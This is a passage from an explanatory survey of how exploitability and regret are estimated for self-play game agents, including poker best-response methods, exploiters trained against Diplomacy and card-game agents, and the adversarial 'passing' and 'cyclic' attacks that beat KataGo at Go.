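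Here $\theta$ is the version of the environment, $U$ is the average score, $\pi$ is the agent's strategy and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best strategy for that version. Suppose reaching the exit scores 1. In a sealed maze, the agent and the best strategy both score 0, so regret is 0. In a maze where the best strategy scores 1 and the agent averages 0.3, regret is 0.7, so the teacher selects this maze over the sealed one.

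Regret resembles exploitability, with the environment taking the place of the opponent, and it comes with a similar guarantee. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that if teacher and agent reach an equilibrium, and the rewards meet certain conditions, the agent can solve every solvable version of the task. But a change that ruins the task for everyone produces no regret and so goes undetected, just as removing the option to bet in Kuhn poker left exploitability at zero.

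In complex environments, nobody knows the best possible score, so researchers have to estimate regret. *TRACED* (2025) describes two estimates, one based on the highest score the agent has reached so far in that version and one based on how far results exceed the agent's own predictions. If the agent has never solved a solvable maze, its highest score there is 0, so the first estimate of regret is also 0 and the teacher can miss exactly the kind of maze it is looking for. Partly for such reasons, some methods now use other objectives, such as how much the agent can still learn from a version, which *DiscoGen* (2026) lists as "learnability".

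Regret can also be used to test trained agents. Samvelyan et al. (2023), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, searched a football simulator for situations in which the agent TiZero had high regret. They found serious tactical weaknesses, even though TiZero had trained for 45 days and was the leading agent for that simulator.

### How MAESTRO picks environments and opponents together

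The difficulty of a game environment depends on the other players in it. An arena with nowhere to hide is dangerous against an opponent who attacks head-on, while winding corridors favour a defensive opponent. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) therefore chooses the training environment and the opponent together. The paper illustrates this dependence with a table of an agent's regret against three opponents in four environments.

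| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that separately picks the opponent and the environment with the highest average regret chooses opponent C in environment 3, where regret is 0.4. A teacher that searches over pairs finds opponent A in environment 1, where regret is 0.6.

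MAESTRO keeps a population of frozen past copies of the agent, each with its own store of high-regret environments. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick an opponent, strongly favouring the one whose store contains the highest regret. All the others keep a minimum chance.
2. Either draw an environment from that opponent's store and train on it, or generate a new one at random.
3. If the environment is new, play it without learning from it, estimate the regret, and store the environment if the estimate is high enough.
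4. From time to time, freeze a copy of the agent and add it to the population with an empty store.

If this process reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game where both players see everything, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy in every environment that the teacher still uses. The guarantee is weaker when players have hidden information. Samvelyan and colleagues leave open when training will reach an equilibrium.

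Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on a version of Laser Tag and on a two-car racing game. The competing methods combined two ways of choosing environments with three ways of choosing opponents, including plain self-play. All the agents then met in cross-play on 13 Laser Tag levels and 21 Formula 1 tracks that none of them had trained on. MAESTRO had the best overall results in both games. Averaged over four levels and three tracks, it also beat specialists that had trained only on the level or track being tested. This is good evidence that varied training helps with new layouts and unfamiliar opponents. But they did not train exploiters against the finished agents, so the results provide little evidence about exploitability. The rules and payoffs also stayed the same.

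Varied training may make agents somewhat weaker against similar agents. *Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) trained agents to play the card game Exploding Kittens using several recipes, two of which differed only in whether at least 40% of training games had to be against a fixed set of other players. Two language models scored 7.3% against agents trained with this minimum and 14.8% against those trained without it. In a tournament among 20 trained agents, however, the agents with the minimum finished 17.7th on average, and those without it finished 14th. The comparison involved only eight agents, and no recipe was repeated with different random seeds, so the trade-off needs more testing.

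### Scoring winnings and exploitability separately

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) argues that neither average winnings nor exploitability is enough on its own. Its benchmark uses 43 scripted bots from programming competitions in the early 2000s. Some are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock and one that follows the digits of pi. Others try to predict the opponent's next throw from its past throws. A game lasts 1,000 throws, with one point for each win and minus one for each loss.

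An agent's first score is its average winnings per game against a randomly chosen bot. Its second is the most that any of the 43 bots wins from it, which is a lower bound on its exploitability.

| Player | Average winnings | Most any bot wins from it |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (scripted bot) | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL (trained against the bots and another PopRL agent) | 258 | 11 |
| Iocaine (scripted bot) | 255 | 5 |
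| Chinchilla 70B (language model, no training on the game) | 201 | 46 |
| Best regret-minimising algorithm | 165 | 16 |
| IMPALA, trained against another IMPALA agent | 16 | 9 |
| Uniformly random throws | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

As in a single round, throwing at random is the only strategy with an exploitability of exactly zero, and it wins nothing on average. (Its 9 in the table is sampling noise.) IMPALA, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to play almost randomly when it trained against another IMPALA agent. The method behind DeepNash was also hard to exploit, but it failed to take advantage of weak players.

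Among the regret-minimising algorithms, which adjust to whatever would have worked best so far, memory increased both the points won and the most points lost to any one bot. One version won 63 points with no memory of specific throws, 168 when it could condition on the last throw and 174 with the last two. Its largest loss to any bot rose from 22 to 48 and then 100. With more memory, an algorithm can find more patterns in its opponents' play, but its own play also becomes more patterned, which opponents can exploit. Winning more didn't always mean losing more, though. When the experimenters instead gave the algorithm six simple rules, such as beating the opponent's last throw, it won 157 points and lost at most 16 to any bot.

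The measure may be the only reason Greenberg appears to escape the trade-off altogether. To win 288 points, it must depart from random play, and any opponent that can predict the departure can exploit it, but no other bot in the collection happened to predict it well.

The benchmark also tests whether training against varied opponents prepares an agent for new ones. IMPALA won about 220 points when it trained against all the bots it would face, and 120 to 130 when it trained against 33 and faced the other 10. Much of the benefit therefore carried over to new opponents, and the agent still did far better than one trained only against its own type, but nearly half of its winnings depended on having trained against the bots it faced.

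### Why an unexploitable agent may win little

Poker shows more precisely how safe play gives up winnings. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, calculated how an equilibrium player does against simple weak opponents in Kuhn poker. Two of these opponents are the "maniac", which always bluffs with the worst card when it can, and the "nit", which never does. Averaged over both seats, the equilibrium player breaks even against both, while a best response would win 0.25 chips a hand from each.

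This happens because an equilibrium player calls just often enough that bluffing with the worst card earns the same as not bluffing. Opponents can then bluff too much or too little without earning less. To profit from these mistakes, a player would call more often against opponents who bluff too much and fold to those who bluff too little, but either change would make that player exploitable by someone else.

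AlphaExploitem is designed to adapt to its opponent while staying safe. It trains against a league of its own past versions and a set of scripted weak players, and it keeps a record of earlier hands against the current opponent. In Leduc poker, it won 1.10 chips a hand from the weak players it had trained with, compared with 0.41 for equilibrium play. Against 12 weak players it had not faced in training, it won 1.16, compared with 0.53 for equilibrium play. Without the record of earlier hands, the same agent won about half as much, so much of the gain came from adapting to the opponent.

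AlphaExploitem also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player, which Murgoci and colleagues take as evidence that adapting did not weaken its basic play. This is weak evidence of low exploitability, because the maniac also breaks even against equilibrium play in Kuhn poker but loses 0.25 chips a hand to a best response. Nobody has measured what a best response would win from AlphaExploitem. An opponent might, for example, play like a maniac for fifty hands and then exploit the agent's adjustments.

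### The disputed points

All sides accept the minimax guarantee. They disagree about how much of it survives in practice, and about what else an agent needs:

- Estimates of exploitability may be too low to trust. When Lanctot and colleagues trained exploiters against each of the 43 bots, the best of the ready-made bots had found only about 75% of the loss that the trained exploiters found. The trained exploiters may have missed more.
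- Hardening may not generalise. Tseng and colleagues found it cheap to defend a Go program against any fixed attack, but not against an attacker that keeps adapting. They think that training on enough attacks might still work, which depends on how much each defence helps against attacks the agent hasn't seen.
- The game may change. MAESTRO's agents coped with new walls and tracks, but a new rule or a different response to the controls might be harder.
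- The company may change. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine booking agents that reserve restaurant tables they may not use, and restaurants that overbook in response, until fully booked restaurants have empty tables. They want tests with other parties that adapt. An exploiter adapts too, but only to beat the agent, while diners and restaurants pursue interests of their own. Large-scale self-play in driving simulators raises the same issue, since other drivers are not trying to make the agent lose.
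- The objective may be wrong. Logic settles that exploitability can't detect this, but not how much harm results, or whether stronger training makes it worse. Trivedi and colleagues add that agents which each meet their specification perfectly can still do harm together.
- Capabilities may grow on both sides. FAR.AI thinks that attackers and defenders could improve at the same rate indefinitely, or that defenders could eventually pull ahead, as they did in cryptography after decades of broken ciphers. Trivedi and colleagues expect more capable agents to provoke stronger reactions from everyone around them, so an agent's own improvement could make its earlier test results less reliable.

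## How exploitability is estimated in games too large to solve

Any published exploitability figure for Go or full-scale poker is only an estimate, and what it means depends on how good the attacker was.

### Why an exact best response needs the whole game tree

A game tree contains every sequence of moves and chance events that the rules allow. To find a best response to a fixed strategy, a program works backwards from the ends of the tree, where the payoffs are. At each of the responder's decisions, it picks the action with the highest average payoff, given the actions it has already chosen for later decisions.

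Hidden information complicates this, because the responder has to choose the same action in all positions it can't tell apart. The program therefore needs the probability of each position, which depends on the agent's strategy. In Kuhn poker, for example, suppose the agent acts first, always bets one chip with the king and bluffs with the jack half the time. When the responder holds the queen and faces a bet, the agent has the king twice as often as the jack. Calling therefore wins 2 chips a third of the time and loses 2 chips the rest of the time, for an average loss of 0.67 chips. Folding loses the ante of 1 chip, so the responder should call. If the agent bluffed with only 10% of its jacks, calling would lose 1.64 chips on average and the responder should fold.

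A full pass repeats this calculation at every decision. It can't skip unlikely branches, because the agent's worst mistake may lie in one that ordinary play never reaches. Timbers and colleagues describe the full pass as barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit hold'em has about $10^{160}$, and Go about $10^{170}$.

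### Why the substitutes give lower bounds

Suppose researchers use an attacker $y'$ in place of the best response to an agent's strategy $x$. Their estimate is

$$v^* - u(x,y') = \text{exploitability}(x) - \left[u(x,y') - \min_y u(x,y)\right].$$

Apart from sampling error, the estimate equals the true exploitability minus the attacker's shortfall, which is the amount by which the attacker does worse than a best response. The shortfall can't be negative, so the estimate can exceed the true exploitability only through sampling error. An estimate of 0.1 could come from an agent with an exploitability of 0.1 and a perfect attacker, or from an agent with an exploitability of 0.9 and an attacker that fell short by 0.8. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that an agent is exploitable, but a low one is evidence of robustness only if there is separate evidence that the attacker was strong.

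An exploiter's win rate can show that the exploiter is weak. A copy of the victim would break even if the two took each seat equally often, so an exploiter that loses more games than it wins is doing worse than a copy would. Savcı's exploiters won fewer than half their games against some of the board-game agents, which suggests that they were well short of a best response. They had trained for 400 updates, and their victims for 1,000. The results still show which agents are harder for a briefly trained opponent to beat. In Hex, however, the exploiters won 89 to 96% of games against every method's agents, so the test could hardly separate the methods.

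### Local best response in poker

Local best response, which Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling devised for poker, saves work by looking only a short way ahead. At each decision, the attacker takes these steps:

1. Work out how likely each of the agent's possible hands is, given its strategy and its actions so far. Hold'em has only 1,326 two-card hands, so a program can list them all.
2. Estimate what each available action would win, assuming that the agent will just call from then on.
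3. Take the action with the highest estimate.

This is a legal strategy, so its winnings are a lower bound on what a best response would win. It also takes little computation, and according to Timbers and colleagues, it can exploit a surprising number of past winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition.

The results of local best response depend on which bets the attacker may consider. Timbers and colleagues found that the method sometimes did better when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet the size of the pot or go all-in. A true best response can ignore extra options that don't help, but local best response may choose a bad bet because the rough estimates in step 2 make it look attractive.

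### Search combined with learning

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific estimate with one that the attacker learns. Their method, approximate best response, resembles AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess, Go and shogi. The attacker samples a hidden state, such as the agent's cards, from the exact probabilities that the agent's strategy implies. It then simulates how play might continue, using a neural network to suggest actions and predict the outcome. After many simulations, it chooses an action and trains the network on the results. Like a true best response, the attacker may use the agent's strategy but not its actual cards.

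The method was tested on agents whose exact NashConv was known. The table gives the share of that NashConv that the neural-network version of the attacker found. In hold'em, local best response was also run for comparison.

| Game | Agent under attack | Exact NashConv | Approximate best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Plays at random | 1.56 | 94% | |
| Liar's Dice | Reinforcement-learning agent | 1.58 | 97% | |
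| Leduc poker | Plays at random | 4.74 | 86% | |
| Leduc poker | Reinforcement-learning agent | 4.78 | 93% | |
| Hold'em | Always folds | 1.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Hold'em | Always calls | 2.33 | 69% | 99% |
| Hold'em | Plays at random | 8.80 | 99% | 65% |

The two attackers have different weaknesses. Local best response assumes that its opponent will always call, so it does very well against one that does. It doesn't plan several steps ahead, which is necessary to exploit a random player. Neither attacker is always stronger, so running both and keeping the higher figure gives a better estimate than either alone.

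Agreement of 86% or more in the small games is encouraging, but every agent in the table plays badly, making large mistakes in almost every hand. A nearly unexploitable agent would make smaller and rarer mistakes, and an attacker might well find a smaller share of them.

Timbers and colleagues then attacked versions of AlphaZero they had trained themselves. In chess, the attacker beat the agent trained for 50,000 batches but not those trained for 100,000 or more. They think it failed against the later versions because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The chess agent was not especially strong. It could beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, at difficulty level 5 but not at any higher level. An ordinary chess program was therefore probably a better attacker than the trained one, so the failed attack is poor evidence that the agent was robust.

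In Go, the attack succeeded however much the agent searched, although it took significantly longer when the agent searched more. The attacker won by getting the agent to end the game on a board that the agent wrongly judged as won. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the agent the win, but the computer rules counted those stones. The agent did lose under the coded rules, but a reader who saw only the win rate might think the attacker had outplayed it at ordinary Go.

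The method also requires a lot of computation. The experiments on large games used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day. In Leduc poker, computing an exact best response takes 30 microseconds, while learning one takes 150 seconds, so the method makes sense only in games where the exact calculation is infeasible.

### Exploiters trained against a frozen agent

Unlike approximate best response, an exploiter trained by ordinary reinforcement learning does not have to list everything the agent might be holding. Freezing the agent makes it part of the environment, like the dice in backgammon, so any algorithm that can learn a single-player task can learn to beat it. The exploiter plays many games against the agent, receives the opposite of the agent's payoff, and adjusts its strategy to score more.

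One of the clearest results comes from France vs. Austria, a popular two-player variant of Diplomacy. Both players write orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time, often choosing from more than $10^{20}$ combinations. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. Top human players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before their games counted. DORA still scored 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical adjustment for luck.

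Bakhtin and colleagues then trained three exploiters. One used a standard algorithm that treated DORA as a black box. The other two started from DORA's two neural networks, one that proposes orders and one that predicts who will win. They also tested a version of DORA that searched more during play, making small changes to promising orders to find better ones.

| Exploiter | Wins against DORA | Wins against DORA with extra search |
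|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 77.0% | not run |
| DORA's networks, retraining only the predictions | 65.7% | 60.5% |
| DORA's networks, retraining both | 90.5% | 85.8% |

If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and we ignore draws, the three exploiters give exploitability estimates of 0.54, 0.31 and 0.81 for the same agent. A team that tried only the weakest exploiter would have reported less than half the loss found with the strongest. With extra search, DORA did better but still lost about six games in seven to the best exploiter.

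DORA was both superhuman and highly exploitable. Bakhtin and colleagues don't find this surprising, because exploiting a fixed agent is much easier than being hard to exploit. To be hard to exploit, an agent has to balance the probabilities of its actions so that no opponent can profit from predicting them, while an exploiter can be completely predictable because the agent it exploits will not adapt.

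Bakhtin and colleagues also made training fast enough for the exploiter to train directly against the searching agent. In Gray and colleagues' earlier work on seven-player Diplomacy, the agent took several seconds per move, so the exploiter trained against a fast network that imitated the agent. An imitation can have different weaknesses from the original.

### Equal strength, unequal exploitability

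DORA's human opponents were much weaker than its exploiters, so it is also useful to compare two equally strong agents. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) makes such a comparison in Legends of Code and Magic, a collectible card game that researchers designed for AI competitions. A player's hidden cards can take about $2^{101}$ forms at the start of a battle, too many to list. The champion program, ByteRL, chooses its actions with a neural network and does no search during play.

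Rubin's agent samples possible sets of hidden cards for the opponent. It plans a whole turn, simulates the opponent's reply for each sample and picks the plan with the best average result. This kind of search has no theoretical guarantee of approaching equilibrium. It assumes that the player can act differently in situations the player cannot tell apart. An agent using this search might therefore have been stronger than ByteRL but easier to exploit.

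An earlier study trained an exploiter that beat ByteRL in about 90% of games. Rubin repeated that attack, then used the same procedure on two versions of the search agent, training each exploiter for 250 rounds.

| Agent under attack | Exploiter's win rate, average of last five tests | Exploiter's highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search over 16 sampled versions | 61.9% | 65.0% |
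| Search over 64 sampled versions | 69.3% | 74.5% |

In ordinary play, a search agent was about even with ByteRL, winning 50.5% of games, but their win rates were 28 percentage points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The comparison is inexact because these results come from different versions of the search agent. The version that won 50.5% used 64 samples and didn't know which cards were in the opponent's deck, while the version that lost 61.9% of games to its exploiter used 16 samples and did know.

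Rubin ran each attack only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Search probably helped against this attack, since both search agents had lower figures. The difference between 61.9% and 69.3% could easily be chance, so it isn't enough to conclude that more sampling makes an agent easier to exploit. The attack was also developed against ByteRL, and it trains a network that doesn't search. An exploiter that searched might close some of the gap.

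### Exact values for five larger games

The most reliable way to compare training methods is to use games that are large enough to be difficult but small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. For years, researchers relied mainly on Leduc poker, which has only 936 situations that players can tell apart. An agent can visit each one many times in training, which is impossible in the games that self-play is meant for.

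Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released programs that compute exact exploitability for five games with between 6 and 27 million such situations. One is a version of Liar's Dice, and the others are two versions each of tic-tac-toe and Hex on three-by-three boards, in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell picks another cell in one version of each game and loses the turn in the other. The programs still cover the whole game tree, but they store strategies roughly 1,000 times more compactly and generate payoffs only when needed. Each calculation takes under two minutes on ordinary hardware.

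They used these programs to compare seven training methods. For each method and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds, which came to 5,250 runs. They then retrained the five best combinations in each case with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. The best of 50 results is partly due to luck, and retraining with new seeds removes that advantage. The 7,000 runs used over 345,000 hours of processor time.

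Three of the methods were generic policy-gradient algorithms, which make actions more likely if they led to good results. The best known is PPO, a standard algorithm for single-player tasks. The other four were designed or adapted for games: PSRO, neural fictitious self-play, the method behind DeepNash, and ESCHER, which adapts a regret-minimising algorithm from poker. The generic methods had the lowest exploitability overall, at roughly similar levels. Neural fictitious self-play and the DeepNash method matched them in a few cases. PSRO sometimes found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex, but in both versions at least half of its settings gave an exploitability of 1, meaning that a best response wins every game.

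This seems to conflict with the evidence that naive self-play cycles between strategies. The likely explanation is that the generic methods had a large bonus for acting randomly, which works much like the penalty in regularised self-play when the reference strategy is an even mix of actions. The best average results came from bonus weights between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to weights between 0 and 0.01. Earlier researchers who ran PPO with the usual settings may have concluded that it was unsuitable when it only needed different settings.

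Rudolph and colleagues' results undermine the assumption that a low-exploitability agent needs a specialised algorithm, but the researchers do not claim that generic methods are better in general. Four of their five games are quite similar, and they tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play. In preliminary experiments, exploitability was still falling when training stopped after 10 million steps.

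They don't compare these exact values with estimates that take little compute for the same agents. They reproduced approximate figures from an earlier paper to check their code, about 0.14 for hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 for one version of hidden Hex. But two estimates can agree because both attackers missed the same weaknesses. The percentages from Timbers and colleagues are more direct evidence of accuracy, and the new programs would allow a similar test in much larger games.

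In the study, the generic methods matched or beat the others in head-to-head play, roughly the same pattern as for exploitability. Playing strength can therefore be a reasonable guide to exploitability when some agents are plainly bad, but DORA and the card-game agents show that it can mislead when agents are strong.

### Fixed opponents and short attacks

Training an exploiter for every agent is expensive, so some benchmarks report the worst result against a fixed set of opponents instead. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, do this for StarCraft II agents that learn from recorded human games. They call an agent's lowest win rate against seven reference opponents its "robustness". (Their formula subtracts this win rate from one, but the published scores fit the win rate itself.)

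The best of their own agents scores 50% because the reference set includes that agent, and any agent scores 50% against itself. The final AlphaStar agent scores 100%, but its Elo rating is 2,968 and the best reference agent's is 1,578, so the result shows only that AlphaStar beats much weaker players every time. It doesn't show how the agent would do against someone who could study it, a question AlphaStar's developers left open. The robustness scores also rank the agents in nearly the same order as their Elo ratings do, so they add little to those ratings.

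A fixed set of opponents is still useful for tracking progress, since every agent faces the same test and running it takes little compute. It works best when the opponents play in very different ways and none of the agents under test has trained against them. But fixed opponents can't adapt to exploit a new agent's particular mistakes.

A few-shot exploiter can adapt to the agent, but only over a small number of games. This is a realistic test for a company that can limit how often outsiders play its agent. DORA's human opponents were close to this kind of attacker, and they lost badly to an agent that trained exploiters beat about 90% of the time. A good result against few-shot exploiters is therefore evidence of robustness to attackers with limited access, but little evidence of robustness to attackers who can play millions of games.

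Timbers and colleagues suggest separately measuring how difficult the attack is. This would distinguish a strong chess program with one obscure weakness from a program that always resigns, because an attacker needs far more training to beat the strong program. Czempin and Gleave's count of training steps to a successful attack is one such measure.

### Scoring whole populations

Methods such as PSRO produce a population of policies, so researchers also need ways to score populations. Balduzzi and colleagues introduced relative population performance, which compares two populations. Each side chooses its best mixture of policies against the other, and the score is the average payoff between the two mixtures. AlphaStar's developers used this measure to compare whole leagues.

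Relative population performance depends on which strategies the other population contains. Suppose one population contains rock and paper, and the other contains rock and scissors. The first population's best mixture is two-thirds rock and one-third paper, which wins an average of one-third of a point per round. The first population therefore looks better, even though an outsider who always plays paper would win an average of two-thirds of a point per round against this mixture. The second population can't exploit this weakness because it doesn't contain paper.

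Population effectivity, from Liu and colleagues, removes this dependence by letting the opponent use any strategy in the game:

$$\text{PE} = \max_{\alpha} \min_y \sum_k \alpha_k\, u(x_k,y).$$

Here $x_k$ are the policies in the population and $\alpha_k$ are their weights in the mixture. The rock-and-paper population does best with one-third rock and two-thirds paper, which loses at most one-third of a point. By symmetry, the rock-and-scissors population can guarantee the same, so the two are equally good on this measure. Adding a policy can never lower the score, because the mixture can give it zero weight. It can, however, make PSRO's chosen mixture more exploitable, because PSRO chooses that mixture to suit the opponents collected so far.

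Exploitability and effectivity can disagree sharply. Liu and colleagues tested several methods on a game with both cyclic and transitive parts. One variant, which rewarded new policies only for behaving differently, produced a population with almost the same effectivity as the method it was based on (−0.126 against −0.125). But it combined these useful policies badly, and the exploitability of its chosen mixture was 0.41, compared with 0.13 for the original.

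Population effectivity is just as hard to estimate as exploitability, because its formula also includes a search over all of the opponent's strategies. Liu and colleagues used PSRO for this search and repeated the measurement with opponents of increasing strength. Their best method scored 0.41 against the weakest opponent and −0.12 against the strongest. An ordinary PSRO population scored −0.02 and −0.55 against the same two opponents, so it appeared almost to break even against the weakest, although the strongest could take more than half a point per game. In a football simulator, Liu and colleagues expected approximate best responses to be inaccurate, so they reported goal difference against the built-in bots instead of either measure.

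### What a credible report contains

A report of low exploitability should include enough detail for readers to judge the attacker, starting with how many games it played, how much computing power it used, and how these compare with the victim's training. Researchers who attack Go programs often state the attack's computing power as a share of the victim's. The report should also include whether the attacker could inspect the victim's network or probabilities, and whether it played the agent as deployed. Rubin attacked versions that did less search than the competition agent, and says that the competition agent's exploitability is unmeasured.

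Attacks should be run from several random seeds. If an attack succeeds from 30% of seeds, a single run will miss the weakness 70% of the time, while ten runs will all miss it less than 3% of the time. But more seeds don't help if every run fails for the same reason. Timbers and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their chess attack. They suggest starting the attacker from networks that have already learned from the victim's games, which gives it a chance of winning early on. The best exploiter of DORA also began with DORA's own networks. A convincing set of attacks would include some that start from scratch, some from the victim and some from another strong player.

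The headline figure should come from the most successful exploiter, since exploitability concerns the best opponent and an average over exploiters understates it. But picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates it. Suppose an exploiter's true win rate is 60% throughout training, and researchers test it at 50 points with 100 games each. The highest of the 50 scores will typically be about 71%. Playing a fresh set of games with the chosen exploiter corrects this overestimate.

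Plotting the attacker's success against its computing budget shows whether the attack was still improving when training stopped. Rubin's exploiter reached 90% against ByteRL within 50 of its 250 rounds, so a longer run would probably have added little. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final figure mostly reflects the budget. A flat curve is better evidence, but it doesn't rule out a later jump, and an attacker that has never won a game also produces one. Whatever the curve's shape, a stronger attacker may later raise the figure.

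The most useful way to check an attacker is to test whether it can find known weaknesses. Before trying the published ByteRL attack on new agents, Rubin reproduced it on ByteRL, with a win rate of 90.1% compared with the original 90.4%. Without this step, the lower win rate of 62% against the search agent could have been due to a badly implemented attack. If an agent has no known weakness, researchers can plant one, for instance by making a copy of the agent that plays badly after a particular sequence of moves. The planted weakness should be about as rare as those the attack is meant to find, because an attacker that can beat a random player may still miss a mistake that comes up once in a thousand games.

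Finally, the report should describe how the attacker wins and how the victim behaves. The Go attack depended on how computer rules treat dead stones, which affects how a developer would respond. Savcı warns that in games where players rarely score, an agent can look hard to exploit just by playing passively. Savcı tested board games partly because they always end in a win, loss or draw.

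## Superhuman Go programs and the opponents trained to beat them

Researchers have attacked Go programs more thoroughly than any other superhuman self-play agents. Since 2022 they have repeatedly trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and its main developer, David Wu, has retrained it to resist them. This makes Go the best available test of whether self-play training that makes a program superhuman also makes it play well against its worst-case opponent.

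### Simulated robots

The method came from a study of much weaker agents. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had each trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary self-play blocker won 47% of games. An exploiter trained for 20 million steps against the frozen runner won 86%. It never stood up, and the sight of it lying contorted on the ground disrupted the runner's movements.

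To confirm this explanation, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the exploiter in 99% of games but lost 78% of games to the ordinary blocker. Unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games.

These robots were well below human level, so more skill might have removed their weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo.

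### Training an exploiter against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, normally 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search that uses the network to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With one visit, KataGo just plays the network's suggestion, and Wang and colleagues rate its play at the level of a weak professional. They estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits.

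The exploiter's design was similar to KataGo's, but its network was much smaller and started from random weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. In ordinary self-play, a program's search uses its own network to predict both players' moves, whereas the exploiter's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The exploiter could run that network on any position but could not inspect its weights.

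A randomly initialized network loses every game to a strong KataGo and so learns little. The exploiter therefore started against an early version of KataGo without search and moved to a stronger opponent whenever it won often enough. It played later versions until it reached the latest one, which was then given increasing amounts of search.

### The passing attack and the scoring dispute

The first exploiter won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo appeared to have an overwhelming lead. KataGo then passed, and the exploiter ended the game by passing too. Under the scoring rules in use, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it, so the scattered stones kept most of KataGo's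 territory from counting. KataGo's network had predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but KataGo lost by about 86.

As in Timbers and colleagues' attack on AlphaZero, the result depended on dead stones that human players would have removed. Some critics suggested that KataGo passed because it was set to play in a human-friendly way. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched those features off. KataGo receives the scoring rules as an input, and had trained under the rules used in the attack at least as often as under any others.

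The loss therefore counts towards KataGo's exploitability. But it is weak evidence of a flaw in KataGo's ordinary Go, and a little search prevents it. The exploiter won 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits and none when it used 32. (A slower exploiter that also simulated KataGo's search won 88% at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16.)

Wang and colleagues also wrote a patch that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The exploiter then lost all 1,000 test games. However, the patch created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should pass, but the patched program had to move. Another exploiter learned to win by setting up these standoffs.

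### The cyclic attack

Repeating the attack on the patched program produced an exploiter that wins by capturing stones, so the scoring dispute doesn't apply to it. Its strategy has three stages:

1. It places a small group that looks dead and gets KataGo to surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring, or "cyclic group".
2. It slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo is far ahead by this point and often plays elsewhere.
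3. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole group, which decides the game.

In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo's estimate of its winning chance passed 90% before move 10. The exploiter set up the small inner group from move 20 and began surrounding the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most of these games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

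Wu suggests that the network passes information from stone to stone around the ring and cannot detect when it has returned to the start. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this. They built pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones broke the ring without affecting who could capture what, and many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

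The exploiter won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. Against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits, far above human level, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It used about 14% of KataGo's training compute. (Tseng and colleagues, who estimate a higher cost for KataGo, put the figure at 10%.)

### Losses to amateurs and transfer to other programs

The opponents that beat KataGo are weak at Go in general, so their wins point to a specific weakness in KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the cyclic exploiter as both Black and White. The exploiter also played over 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The passing exploiter was weaker still, and lost to an amateur by 314.5 and 253.5 points in games listed on *Human games*, a page of the project's game records.

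The exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats any amateur, and amateurs beat the exploiter. These results show that a superhuman program can be part of a cycle like this. Some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which would make such cycles rare among strong programs.

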